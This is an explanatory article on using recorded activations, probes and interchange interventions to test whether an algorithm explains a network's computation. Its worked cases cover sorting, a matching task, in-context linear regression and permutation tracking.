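# Using traces of intermediate activations to judge whether one system explains another's computation

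## What an activation trace is and what it is meant to show

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate results, called activations, which are numbers or lists of numbers. Since a network is a program on an ordinary computer, anyone with a copy of it can save every activation it produces on a given input. An activation trace is the saved record of these activations, in the order of the computation.

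Researchers use such traces to test explanations of what a network computes. A candidate explanation is another system whose workings people already understand, such as a sorting algorithm, a short program, or a simpler network. It is meant to match the network's method as well as its outputs. If a network sorts lists by the same method as a known algorithm, it should pass through states that correspond to the algorithm's states, and the trace should contain them.

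Activation traces are unusually good scientific records. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it repeat perfectly, and a researcher can change any number in it at any moment. They add that networks are still hard to understand. The trace of one page of text in a large language model holds many millions of unlabeled numbers. Most of the difficulty lies in relating those numbers to states that a person can follow, and in telling a real correspondence from one that the researcher has read into the trace.

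### Recording a forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of a network from input to output. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below and computes a new list for each token position, mixing in information from other positions. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a score for every possible next token. The states of a forward pass therefore form a grid of layers by token positions, with a list of numbers in each cell.

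*The Hook System*, a guide to the TransformerLens software library for studying language models, describes the usual tool for recording activations, called a hook. A hook is a small function attached to a named point in the network. During the forward pass, the function receives the value at that point and can copy it to record the run, or change or replace it to interfere with the run.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a reference page for the same library, describes an example in which a tiny eight-layer model runs on the words "Why did the chicken cross the". With a start marker, these fill seven token positions. The residual stream has 64 numbers at each position, and the library saves it before each layer and after the last, which gives 4,032 numbers for six words, not counting anything inside the layers. The example then passes each of the nine saved states at the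 last position through the model's final stage, as though the computation had ended there, and records where "road" ranks among the 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary. Counting from zero, its rank is 4,442 before the first layer, 408 before the fifth, 78 before the seventh, 387 before the eighth, and 6 at the end.

A researcher also has to choose what to record within a layer. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other positions and adds its result to a running total. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes experiments that saved both the updated total and the attention result alone. Both records have one list per token position, but a quantity that is easy to find in one may be hard to find in the other, so "the state at layer five" is ambiguous. Recording no longer requires slow research software. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that captures internal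 states inside vLLM, an engine for running language models at high speed.

### Traces of programs

The word "trace" comes from programming. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) defines the trace of a program as the sequence of lines the computer executes, with the values of the variables after each line. One of its sample programs takes a number, sets a counter to 2, and then lowers the counter by one and doubles the number until the counter reaches 0. If the number starts at 8, the counter and number take the values (2, 8), (1, 8), (1, 16), (0, 16) and (0, 32), and the program returns 32.

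Everything in that trace has a name, so a reader knows which value is the counter, but activations are unnamed. A program's loop also runs as many times as the input requires, whereas a forward pass, as Nye and colleagues stress, has a fixed number of layers, so one step will not always correspond to one layer. Nye and colleagues went on to train language models to write out program traces as text before answering. The models produce this text as output over many forward passes, and it is different from the activations that generate it.

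Papers on neural networks use the word "trace" inconsistently. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) uses the term "internal activation traces" for records taken at seven points in a network that classifies speech. It compares traces from two runs of the same network, which only requires subtracting one list of numbers from the other and dividing the size of the difference by the size of the original. Many other papers refer to the same kind of record as cached activations or an activation cache.

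### Same answers, different steps

Matching outputs are weak evidence that two systems compute in the same way. On each pass, insertion sort inserts the next number into a sorted stretch at the left of the list. Bubble sort goes along the whole list on each pass and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, so the largest remaining number ends up at the right. They sort the list 4, 3, 2, 1 as follows.

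| | Insertion sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| After pass 1 | 3 4 2 1 | 3 2 1 4 |
| After pass 2 | 2 3 4 1 | 2 1 3 4 |
| After pass 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Both procedures sort every list correctly, so no collection of inputs and outputs, however large, can tell them apart. The intermediate states can.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found this kind of gap when they trained a standard network from CLRS, a benchmark built on textbook algorithms, to sort lists of 16 numbers. The network applies the same processing stage once for each step of insertion sort. Its training penalises errors in the final order and in predicting insertion sort's state at each step. Over 1,000 rounds of training, errors in the final order fell quickly, while errors in the intermediate states barely fell.

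Mylonas and Spyropoulos then took states from the middle of the run and passed them through the network's output stage, much as in the chicken example. After step 4, the states for 32 of 64 test lists already decoded to a fully sorted list, and after step 10 the states for 52 did. Insertion sort itself finished none of the 64 before step 14. The network had evidently found some quicker method, but the experiment shows when the output stage could extract a sorted list and reveals little about how the network sorted it.

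The difference mattered in practice. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built another network that must convert its states to a fixed set of symbols after every step, and gave it extra training signals about the algorithm's inner loop. After training only on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. Without the extra signals, it failed even on lists of 16.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own. But an algorithm such as insertion sort implies no activations. Its states are positions and comparisons, so comparing them with a trace requires a translation between the two.

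### A network small enough to check by hand

The translation is a state map, a rule that turns the network's activations into states of the candidate explanation. It assigns a group of activations to each variable of the candidate and specifies which activation values stand for which value of the variable. Some activations may have no counterpart in the candidate.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a network for a task from animal and child psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The candidate explanation is the obvious algorithm. Its variable B1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it does not, B2 does the same for the second pair, and the answer C is 1 ("yes") if B1 and B2 are equal.

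The network receives four numbers, x1 to x4, here each 0 or 1. It computes four values in a first hidden layer, four in a second, and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
- k1 = max(0, (h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)), k2 = max(0, (h3 + h4) − (h1 + h2)), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4
- y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99 k3 − 0.99 k4)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and h3 + h4 is the same for the second, so k1 + k2 measures how far apart the two differences are. That sum would be enough if inputs were always 0 or 1, but the terms with 0.99 matter when inputs can take other values. If the first pair differs by 2 and the second by 1, then k1 + k2 is 1, which would wrongly mean "no" on its own. Subtracting 0.99 × 3 brings the total below zero, so the output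 is 0. If the 0.99 terms were added instead, two mismatched pairs would always give "no".

In the state map of Geiger, Harding and Icard, B1 is 1 when h1 equals h2, B2 is 1 when h3 equals h4, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart. The traces for four inputs, one of each kind, look like this:

| Input | First hidden layer | B1, B2 | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
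|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1,1) | (0,0,0,0) | 1, 1 | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | yes |
| (1,1,0,1) | (0,0,0,1) | 1, 0 | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) | 0, 1 | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | no |
| (1,0,0,1) | (1,0,0,1) | 0, 0 | (0,0,1,1) | 0 | yes |

### Do the recorded states match?

For each of the 16 possible inputs, the mapped states match the algorithm's states on that input. Checking for this match is the simplest test of a candidate explanation, and it requires only the recording.

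A hand-built network comes with its state map. For a trained network, the researcher usually has to find one, commonly with a probe, which is a small model trained to read a given quantity from recorded activations. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a language model that compares numbers, using a separate linear probe for every layer and token position. The probes were trained on activations from prompts with two numbers to recover the size of each number and which was larger. A fifth of the 2,000 prompts were used only for scoring. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the activations carry the quantity.

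A matching trace does not show that the network uses the recorded information. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a rival circuit for the two-pair task in which one variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the answer. A second variable, D2, computes the final verdict directly from all four inputs, and the circuit copies D2 as its answer. Yet a state map that sets B1 to D1, and sets B2 to 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and to 0 otherwise, recovers the algorithm's states on all 16 inputs. On (1,1,0,1), for instance, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so the map correctly gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0.

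For this reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set further conditions for activations to represent a property. The network must use the information for its task, and a researcher must be able to make the activations represent the property when the input lacks it.

### Does a swapped state have the predicted effect?

An interchange intervention tests both conditions. It uses two inputs, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records its activations. Then the researcher runs it on the base and, partway through, replaces the activations that belong to one variable with the values from the source. The network finishes its computation from this altered state. The researcher also runs the algorithm on the base, with the same variable set to its value on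 the source, and compares the algorithm's answer with the network's.

With (1,1,0,1) as the base and (1,0,0,0) as the source, swapping B1 in the algorithm changes it from 1 to 0 while B2 stays at 0, so the answer should change from "no" to "yes". In the network, the swap changes the first two hidden values from (0,0) to (1,0), which makes the first hidden layer (1,0,0,1). The second hidden layer becomes (0,0,1,1), the sum inside the output is −1.98, and the output is 0, which means "yes". The network's answer therefore follows the swapped activations, which represent a mismatch that the input does not contain.

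The later stages depend on h1 and h2 only through their sum, so all 256 combinations of base and source give the answer that the algorithm predicts, for B1 and for B2. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked a larger network of the same design by computer, with three shapes in place of 0 and 1. Its 81 possible inputs allow 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 of a base with a separate source for each variable. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. Interchange intervention accuracy is their term for the share of swaps on which the two agree. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the algorithm have matching effects.

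The same swap fails in the rival circuit. Overwriting D1 changes nothing downstream, so the answer stays at "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes". The circuit agrees with the algorithm in 128 of the 256 combinations, exactly those in which base and source have the same value of B1 and the swap should change nothing. A variable with no influence can therefore score 50%, and the informative swaps are those that should change the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that a more elaborate operation, which also rewrites the rule for D2, restores the agreement, and that with no limit on such translations one can match nearly any network to any algorithm.

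Many papers call the swap activation patching, and often use it without a candidate explanation to find which cells of the grid matter. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes the usual workflow, in which activations are cached from a clean run and inserted into a later one. The "causal traces" in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* are maps of patching results. They show, for every layer and token position, how far restoring the clean state there undoes the effect of changing one of the numbers in the prompt. In that phrase, "trace" means the result of an experiment that shows where a computation happens but not what it computes.

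How much of the state is swapped also matters. In the speech network of *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, replacing the complete output of a processing block served only to check that the swapping procedure worked. The rest of the network receives no other input, so it must reproduce the clean result whatever the block computes. A swap bears on an explanation when it replaces only part of the state.

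### Can a step of one system stand in for a step of the other?

A swap changes the input to the network's later stages but not the stages themselves. Another test is whether a step of the candidate explanation could replace a step of the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) requires this for every component that an explanation covers. The explanation must be detailed enough to rebuild what the component computes, to within a chosen tolerance. If every component has an exact replacement, the reassembled parts reproduce the whole network. If the tolerance is above zero, small errors may add up from one part to the next.

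Suppose the algorithm computes B1 and B2 for the input (1,1,0,1) in the two-pair network, and we translate the results back into activations, using (0,0) for a matching pair and (1,0) for a mismatched one. The first hidden layer changes from (0,0,0,1) to (0,0,1,0), but the output is still 0.01. The algorithm's step does not preserve which member of the second pair was larger, and the later stages do not use that information. Whether the replacement counts as faithful depends on the measure. It is perfect when judged by its effect on the output, but the distance between the two activation vectors is about 1.41, which is more than the original vector's length of 1.

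Gauderis and colleagues let the investigator choose both the measure and the data. Data from ordinary inputs show whether the explanation matches the network in normal operation, and data from interventions show whether it also matches the network's causal structure.

The result also depends on the size of the replaced step. The rival circuit passes if the algorithm replaces its whole middle layer at once. The algorithm can compute B1 and B2, set D1 to B1, and set D2 to 1 when B1 and B2 are equal, and every answer is then correct. The circuit fails if its components are replaced one at a time, because D2 depends directly on all four inputs and no single step of the algorithm does.

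## Linear regression from examples: matching layers to the steps of an algorithm

A language model can often solve a new case after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, even though its parameters don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the simplest setting for studying it uses numbers instead of language. Each prompt contains pairs of an input x, a list of numbers, and a target y, a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights w stay the same within a prompt and change from one prompt to the next. Each prompt ends with a new x, and a small transformer trained on many such prompts has to predict its y.

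This is linear regression, and several textbook algorithms solve it by improving an estimate of w step by step. A transformer also works in steps, one per layer. The dispute is over whether the layers carry out the steps of one of these algorithms, and if so, which one.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the squared error on the examples fastest. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single attention layer can compute one such step. With N examples and a step size η, the first step gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples. The prediction for a new input x is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), where xᵢ·x multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. An attention layer also adds up contributions from other positions,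 each weighted by how well that position matches the current one. If the match is xᵢ·x and the contribution is yᵢ, the two sums are the same up to the factor η/N, which the layer's weights can supply. The construction leaves out softmax, the function that standard attention uses to turn matches into positive weights that add up to 1.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of this kind, the layers reached the same error as one gradient step. The trained weights also matched the hand-built ones, after correcting for rescalings that cancel out. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do. Both the weights and a proof therefore support the explanation for one layer without softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues also proposed the same mechanism for transformers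 in general, but that claim is contested.

### Gradient descent and iterative Newton

Write the inputs as the rows of a table X and the targets as a list y. Then Xᵀy is the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, and S = XᵀX records how widely the inputs spread in each direction. With enough examples, the exact answer is w = S⁻¹Xᵀy. The two main candidates approach it differently:

- Gradient descent: new w = w − η(Sw − Xᵀy)
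- Iterative Newton: new M = 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy

In the Newton method, M is a running estimate of the inverse of S. Suppose S is just the number 4, so its inverse is 0.25, and M starts at 0.125. The next three values of M are 0.1875, 0.2344 and 0.2490. The relative error starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039, so each iteration squares it. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error in each direction by a fixed factor. If that factor is one half, gradient descent needs 15 steps to match four Newton iterations.

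Gradient descent is also slow when the inputs spread unevenly. If S is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step size above 0.02 makes the first direction diverge. At 0.01, the error in the other direction shrinks by only 1% per step, and cutting it to a hundredth takes 459 steps. Iterative Newton, started from M = S/10,000, takes 16. The ratio of the largest spread to the smallest is the condition number, κ. To reach an error ε, gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε), while iterative Newton takes a number proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε).

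### How Fu and colleagues compared the traces

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this gap in speed to tell the candidates apart. They trained a standard 12-layer transformer with softmax attention and the GPT-2 architecture on prompts with 20 unknown weights and up to 40 noiseless examples.

Both algorithms have a current w after every step, but we can't read a w directly from the transformer. Fu and colleagues therefore froze the network and trained a new output stage for each layer to predict y from that layer's activations. This gives 12 predictions for each question, one per layer. The chicken example in the previous section instead reused the model's own final stage.

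They compared these answers with the algorithms in two ways. To measure the similarity of errors, they listed a layer's errors after one example, two examples and so on up to 40, and made the same list for an algorithm stopped after k steps. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated, and averaged it over many prompts. To measure the similarity of induced weights, they held the examples fixed, gave a layer many different questions, fitted a w to its answers, and compared that w with the algorithm's.

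Each layer's best-matching step is the k with the highest score. If a transformer and an algorithm converge at the same rate, the best-matching step should increase linearly with layer number.

For iterative Newton they did. Layers 3, 4 and 5 best matched 2, 5 and 8 iterations, and by layer 9 the count was 20, or about three iterations per layer. The last layers broke the trend because both the network and the algorithm had by then converged on the least-squares answer. For gradient descent the counts grew far faster:

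| Layer | Best-matching Newton iterations | Similarity of errors | Best-matching gradient steps | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.954 | 50 | 0.946 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | about 200 | 0.974 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 0.988 | 400–1,000 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 900 or more | 0.986 |

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a condition number of 100, choosing new wide and narrow directions for every prompt so that no fixed rescaling could help. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer ended up close to 21 Newton iterations, much as before.

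They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time and carries what it has read in a limited memory. Its predictions did not improve with depth, since an output stage on the first layer did as well as the full ten-layer network. Retraining the output stage therefore does not by itself create steady progress from layer to layer, as one might worry it does. The LSTM's overall error was about that of five Newton iterations, but unlike them, it did better on recent examples than on early ones. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which uses one example per step (a similarity of 0.954, against 0.920 for Newton).

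### How much the match can carry

The similarity scores themselves are weak evidence. In layers 1 and 2, the errors have a similarity of 0.92 to one Newton iteration and 0.95 to one gradient step, yet the similarity of induced weights is about zero. The errors probably match because both the early layers and an algorithm that has barely started predict roughly zero, which gives errors of about −y. The later scores mostly reflect positions where the examples do not yet determine w, because an accurate method makes almost no error once a prompt holds more than 20 noiseless examples.

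High scores also don't single out Newton's method. Fu and colleagues tested conjugate gradient, a faster relative of gradient descent, and its best scores from layer 3 to layer 9 are at least as high as Newton's. The widening gap between its best-matching steps counts against it. BFGS, a method that builds its own estimate of the inverse, also gives a straight line over the later layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for uneven spread as Newton's does.

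They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. That construction would need 28 layers to run the 20 iterations matched at layer 9, so the trained network must be doing something else. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of faster methods that raise the error to a higher power at each step. Each Newton iteration squares the error, so three iterations raise it to the eighth power. A layer that matches three Newton iterations could therefore equally be running one step of an eighth-order method.

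The new output stages are also probes and have the same limits as other probes. Fu and colleagues ran no interchange interventions. Nobody knows whether altering the estimate at layer 5 would change the later layers as it would in Newton's method.

### A gradient method with Newton's rate

The argument from speed assumes that gradient methods are slow. Plain gradient descent is, but von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper networks without softmax learn a variant, which they called GD++. Each layer makes two changes, with positive constants a and b:

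- new xᵢ = xᵢ − aSxᵢ
- new yᵢ = yᵢ − b(c·xᵢ), where c is the sum of all yᵢxᵢ

The change to y is a gradient step, after which yᵢ holds the part of the target that is still unexplained. The change to x shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If a is one third of the inverse of the largest spread, a condition number of 100 falls to about 45, 20, 9, 4 and 2 over five layers, which makes gradient steps far more effective.

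Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++ needs a number of layers proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), the same scaling as iterative Newton. A straight line of best-matching steps therefore cannot distinguish the two. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues cite the proof as support, because GD++ gets its speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. On that reading, both camps were partly right, and the convergence rate was a poor way to decide between gradient descent and Newton.

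Later work has largely settled what the layers compute in networks without softmax. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to fill in a hidden block of a table, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. After training, each layer's weights reduced almost entirely to three numbers, from which they read off an update rule. They ran the rule alongside the network and compared the full state after each of four layers. The squared difference, relative to the size of the state, stayed below 0.0006. This comparison is much stricter than Fu's because the rule's states are tables of the same shape as the network's, so the two can be compared directly, without a fitted output stage.

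For a single target, the rule is GD++, but Lutz and colleagues object to that name because the network never stores or updates a w, and they consider the rule closer to Newton's method. The result does not apply to the standard transformer that Fu and colleagues studied.

### Inputs unlike the training data

We can also test whether a network runs an algorithm by giving it unfamiliar inputs. Gradient descent and iterative Newton are both linear in the targets, so multiplying every y by 10 multiplies every error by 10 and the squared error by 100. When Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, scaled the targets this way for a standard 12-layer transformer, its squared error grew by a factor of about 100 million. They also trained separate networks of up to 64 layers. Up to a point, extra depth reduced the error faster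 than extra gradient steps would, in line with Fu's finding, but going from 32 to 64 layers changed little. The best networks got no lower than a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, nearly a million times the error gradient descent eventually reaches. The architecture may be part of the cause, since Liu and colleagues proved that a single softmax attention layer cannot exactly square a number.

*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) used the same problem size as Fu and colleagues, 20 weights and 40 examples, but drew the training inputs from only 10 of the 20 dimensions. Least squares works equally well in any direction, but the transformer did well in the 10 dimensions it had trained on and badly in the other 10. Its errors also differed from those of least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input, so it was not simply doing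 that either. Even on familiar inputs, once there were more than 20 examples, its error was several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares. This is compatible with Fu's scores of 0.99, because errors at those positions hardly affect the scores.

These results are consistent with the claim that, on inputs like its training data, a standard transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer at about the rate of a second-order method, down to a limited precision. They rule out the stronger claim that it learns a general regression algorithm.

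Work from 2026 has again raised the question of whether very small trained networks perform gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer without softmax that computes the least-squares line directly from a formula, and calls the evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gradient descent needs four steps to match a trained two-layer network, but the known construction needs three layers to perform two steps. This is evidence against plain gradient descent, though GD++ shows that a layer can do more than a plain step. The evidence for the direct formula is also incomplete, because in one training run the network may not have performed the division that the formula requires.

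### Language models in use

All of these networks were trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this shows that some weights make a transformer behave like gradient descent, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, an early open model from Meta, von Oswald's construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that compute attention matches to zero. LLaMa-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

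Their other main argument is that gradient descent, unlike a language model, is insensitive to the order of the examples. Both gradient descent and iterative Newton use the examples only through the sums S and Xᵀy, which do not depend on order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed with the order. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) points out that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it processes the examples one at a time. This removes the contradiction but is not evidence that a language model performs such updates. The same paper is sceptical of a more ambitious proposal, in which a transformer trains a smaller transformer inside its own forward pass, and reports no indication that real models do this.

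## Tracking a shuffled order: telling four algorithms apart by their intermediate states

Gradient descent, Newton's method and related methods all refine a single estimate, so the regression experiments could distinguish them mainly by speed. Explanations are easier to tell apart when they predict different partial results in different parts of the network. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, chose a task with this property. A language model reads a series of rearrangements of a few objects and has to give the objects' current order after each one.

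Three objects have six possible orders and five have 120. Many other tasks, such as evaluating a true-or-false formula, reduce to reordering five objects. The number of objects affects which algorithms are possible. A circuit of fixed depth can find the final order of three objects after any number of reorderings, but for five objects the depth appears to need to grow with the logarithm of that number.

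### Eight rearrangements and four algorithms

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through these eight steps:

| Step | Rearrangement | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap places 1 and 2 | BAC |
| 2 | swap places 2 and 3 | BCA |
| 3 | move the last object to the front | ABC |
| 4 | swap places 1 and 3 | CBA |
| 5 | swap places 1 and 2 | BCA |
| 6 | move the first object to the end | CAB |
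| 7 | swap places 2 and 3 | CBA |
| 8 | move the last object to the front | ACB |

We call the rearrangements a₁ to a₈ and the orders that follow them s₁ to s₈. Several rearrangements in a row have the same effect as a single one. For example, steps 7 and 8 together, written a₇a₈, turn ABC into BAC, which is the same as swapping the first two places.

Li and colleagues compare four algorithms. After layer l, position t holds the following:

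- Sequential: s_t if l is at least t − 1, and otherwise only a_t. Each layer adds one rearrangement to the finished part.
- Parallel: s_t at every position after a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the series.
- Associative: the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements up to and including a_t, or s_t if the series so far is no longer than that. Each layer joins neighbouring blocks.
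- Parity-associative: the parity of s_t from an early layer on, plus the remaining information, which builds up in blocks as in the associative algorithm. Parity means whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to produce an order.

The next table shows what position 8 holds in the example and, in brackets, the share of the eight orders that are complete at their own positions. Layer 0 is the input. The table assumes the parallel algorithm needs two layers and parity needs one.

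| Layer | Sequential | Parallel | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₈ (1/8) | a₈ (1/8) | a₈ (1/8) | a₈ (1/8) |
| 1 | a₈ (2/8) | a₈ (1/8) | a₇a₈ (2/8) | parity of s₈, rest of a₇a₈ (2/8) |
| 2 | a₈ (3/8) | s₈ (8/8) | a₅a₆a₇a₈ (4/8) | parity of s₈, rest of a₅a₆a₇a₈ (4/8) |
| 3 | a₈ (4/8) | s₈ (8/8) | s₈ (8/8) | s₈ (8/8) |
| 7 | s₈ (8/8) | s₈ (8/8) | s₈ (8/8) | s₈ (8/8) |

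After layer 2 of the associative algorithm, position 8 holds the net effect of steps 5 to 8, which is to move the last object to the front. It holds an order of the objects only at the end, when layer 3 applies this move to s₄, the order CBA at position 4, and gets ACB.

The bracketed fractions also give the share of orders that a probe should read correctly at each layer. For a series of length T, the share at layer l is about l/T in the sequential algorithm and 2^l/T in the associative one. In the parity-associative algorithm, a probe for parity alone should succeed at every position from layer 1 on. Five of the eight steps in the example are swaps, so s₈ is odd and must be BAC, ACB or CBA.

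### How long a prefix must be restored

Li and colleagues also use a kind of activation patching they call prefix patching. They take a clean series and a corrupted one that differs only in its first rearrangement. During the corrupted run, they restore the clean activations at the first k positions of one layer and check whether the model then gives the clean answer.

In the associative algorithm, position 8 holds a₅a₆a₇a₈ after layer 2, which has yet to be combined with s₄ from position 4. Restoring positions 1 to 4 at that layer brings back the clean answer, while restoring only positions 1 to 3 has no effect. The shortest prefix that works is therefore 1, 2, 4 and 8 positions long at layers 0 to 3. In the sequential algorithm, it grows by one position per layer. In the parallel algorithm, one position is enough until the circuit has finished, and after that every position must be restored.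 For these three algorithms, the required length equals the number of complete orders in the table.

The parity-associative algorithm gives two patterns. If the clean and corrupted series end in orders of the same parity, the lengths are again 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the parities differ, position 8 holds the wrong parity after layer 1. Restoring four positions at layer 2 then corrects everything except the parity, and only restoring all eight positions recovers the clean answer.

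The measure for such partial recoveries is the normalized logit difference:

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Here LD is the log probability of the clean answer minus the log probability of the corrupted answer, and the subscript shows which run it comes from. If LD is 6 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the NLD is 6/12, or 0.5. An NLD of 1 means patching fully restores the clean LD, and 0 means patching has no effect on it.

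### Two algorithms in trained networks

Li and colleagues generated a million series of 100 rearrangements for three objects and another million for five. They trained models on 90% of the series and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, pretrained on ordinary text. The training supplied the correct order after every step.

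The trained networks fell into two groups, sometimes when only the order of their training data differed. In one group, the required prefix grew exponentially with depth, as in the associative algorithm. The other group also had a middle region where restoring a prefix moved the answer only partway, and the answers there had the wrong parity. When Li and colleagues used only pairs of series with the same final parity, both groups showed the same exponential curve.

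The probe results matched the swap results, and every network with the associative pattern in one test had it in the other. In both groups, the share of orders the probes could read rose roughly exponentially with depth. A linear probe could read the parity from intermediate layers in parity-associative networks, but only from the last layer or not at all in associative networks. Around layer 2 of the parity-associative networks for three objects, the probe gave the correct order a probability of one third, the best possible from parity alone.

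Attention patterns support the same conclusion. An attention head is the part of a layer that determines which positions to read from. In a parity-associative network for three objects, one early head gave significantly more weight to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the series lengths tested. No head in the associative networks did so at more than 6% of lengths.

The two groups also made different errors. Both were close to perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. In associative networks, accuracy on orders and accuracy on parities fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative networks, the parities stayed correct on longer series than the orders did. These networks also learned parity for all 100 steps before they learned the orders, whereas associative networks learned both together. Associative networks generally trained faster and did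 better on longer series.

Model size had little influence on which algorithm a network learned. Networks with the GPT-2 design split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they had not. Networks first trained to predict the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Networks first trained to predict the next item in sequences with a topic-like statistical structure always learned the associative algorithm, but training first on random sequences had no such effect. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified networks by their errors after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the complete pattern of probe and swap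 results.

They stress that a model using an algorithm must produce the readings that algorithm predicts, but that producing them doesn't prove the model uses it. The probes looked for complete orders and the swaps tracked the influence of the first rearrangement, so neither directly measured a partial product such as a₅a₆a₇a₈, the associative algorithm's most distinctive prediction. An interchange intervention on such a product would be a stronger test. The evidence against the sequential algorithm is also less informative than it may seem, because the algorithm in the form given here needs 99 layers for 100 rearrangements. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because that algorithm was a real option for three objects.

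### The same problem in other models

Later work supports the idea that parity is an easy first stage. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers with two, four or eight layers to combine such series in one forward pass. Accuracy stayed high only up to a length that grew with the number of layers. When five-object series exceeded that length, some networks still found the parity and guessed among the 60 orders that share it, which gives an accuracy of 1/60, while others guessed among all 120 orders.

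He and his colleagues saw the same thing in a related problem with 60 possible answers. The networks narrowed these to four almost without error, then picked the right one a quarter of the time. In both problems, the networks had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the steps.

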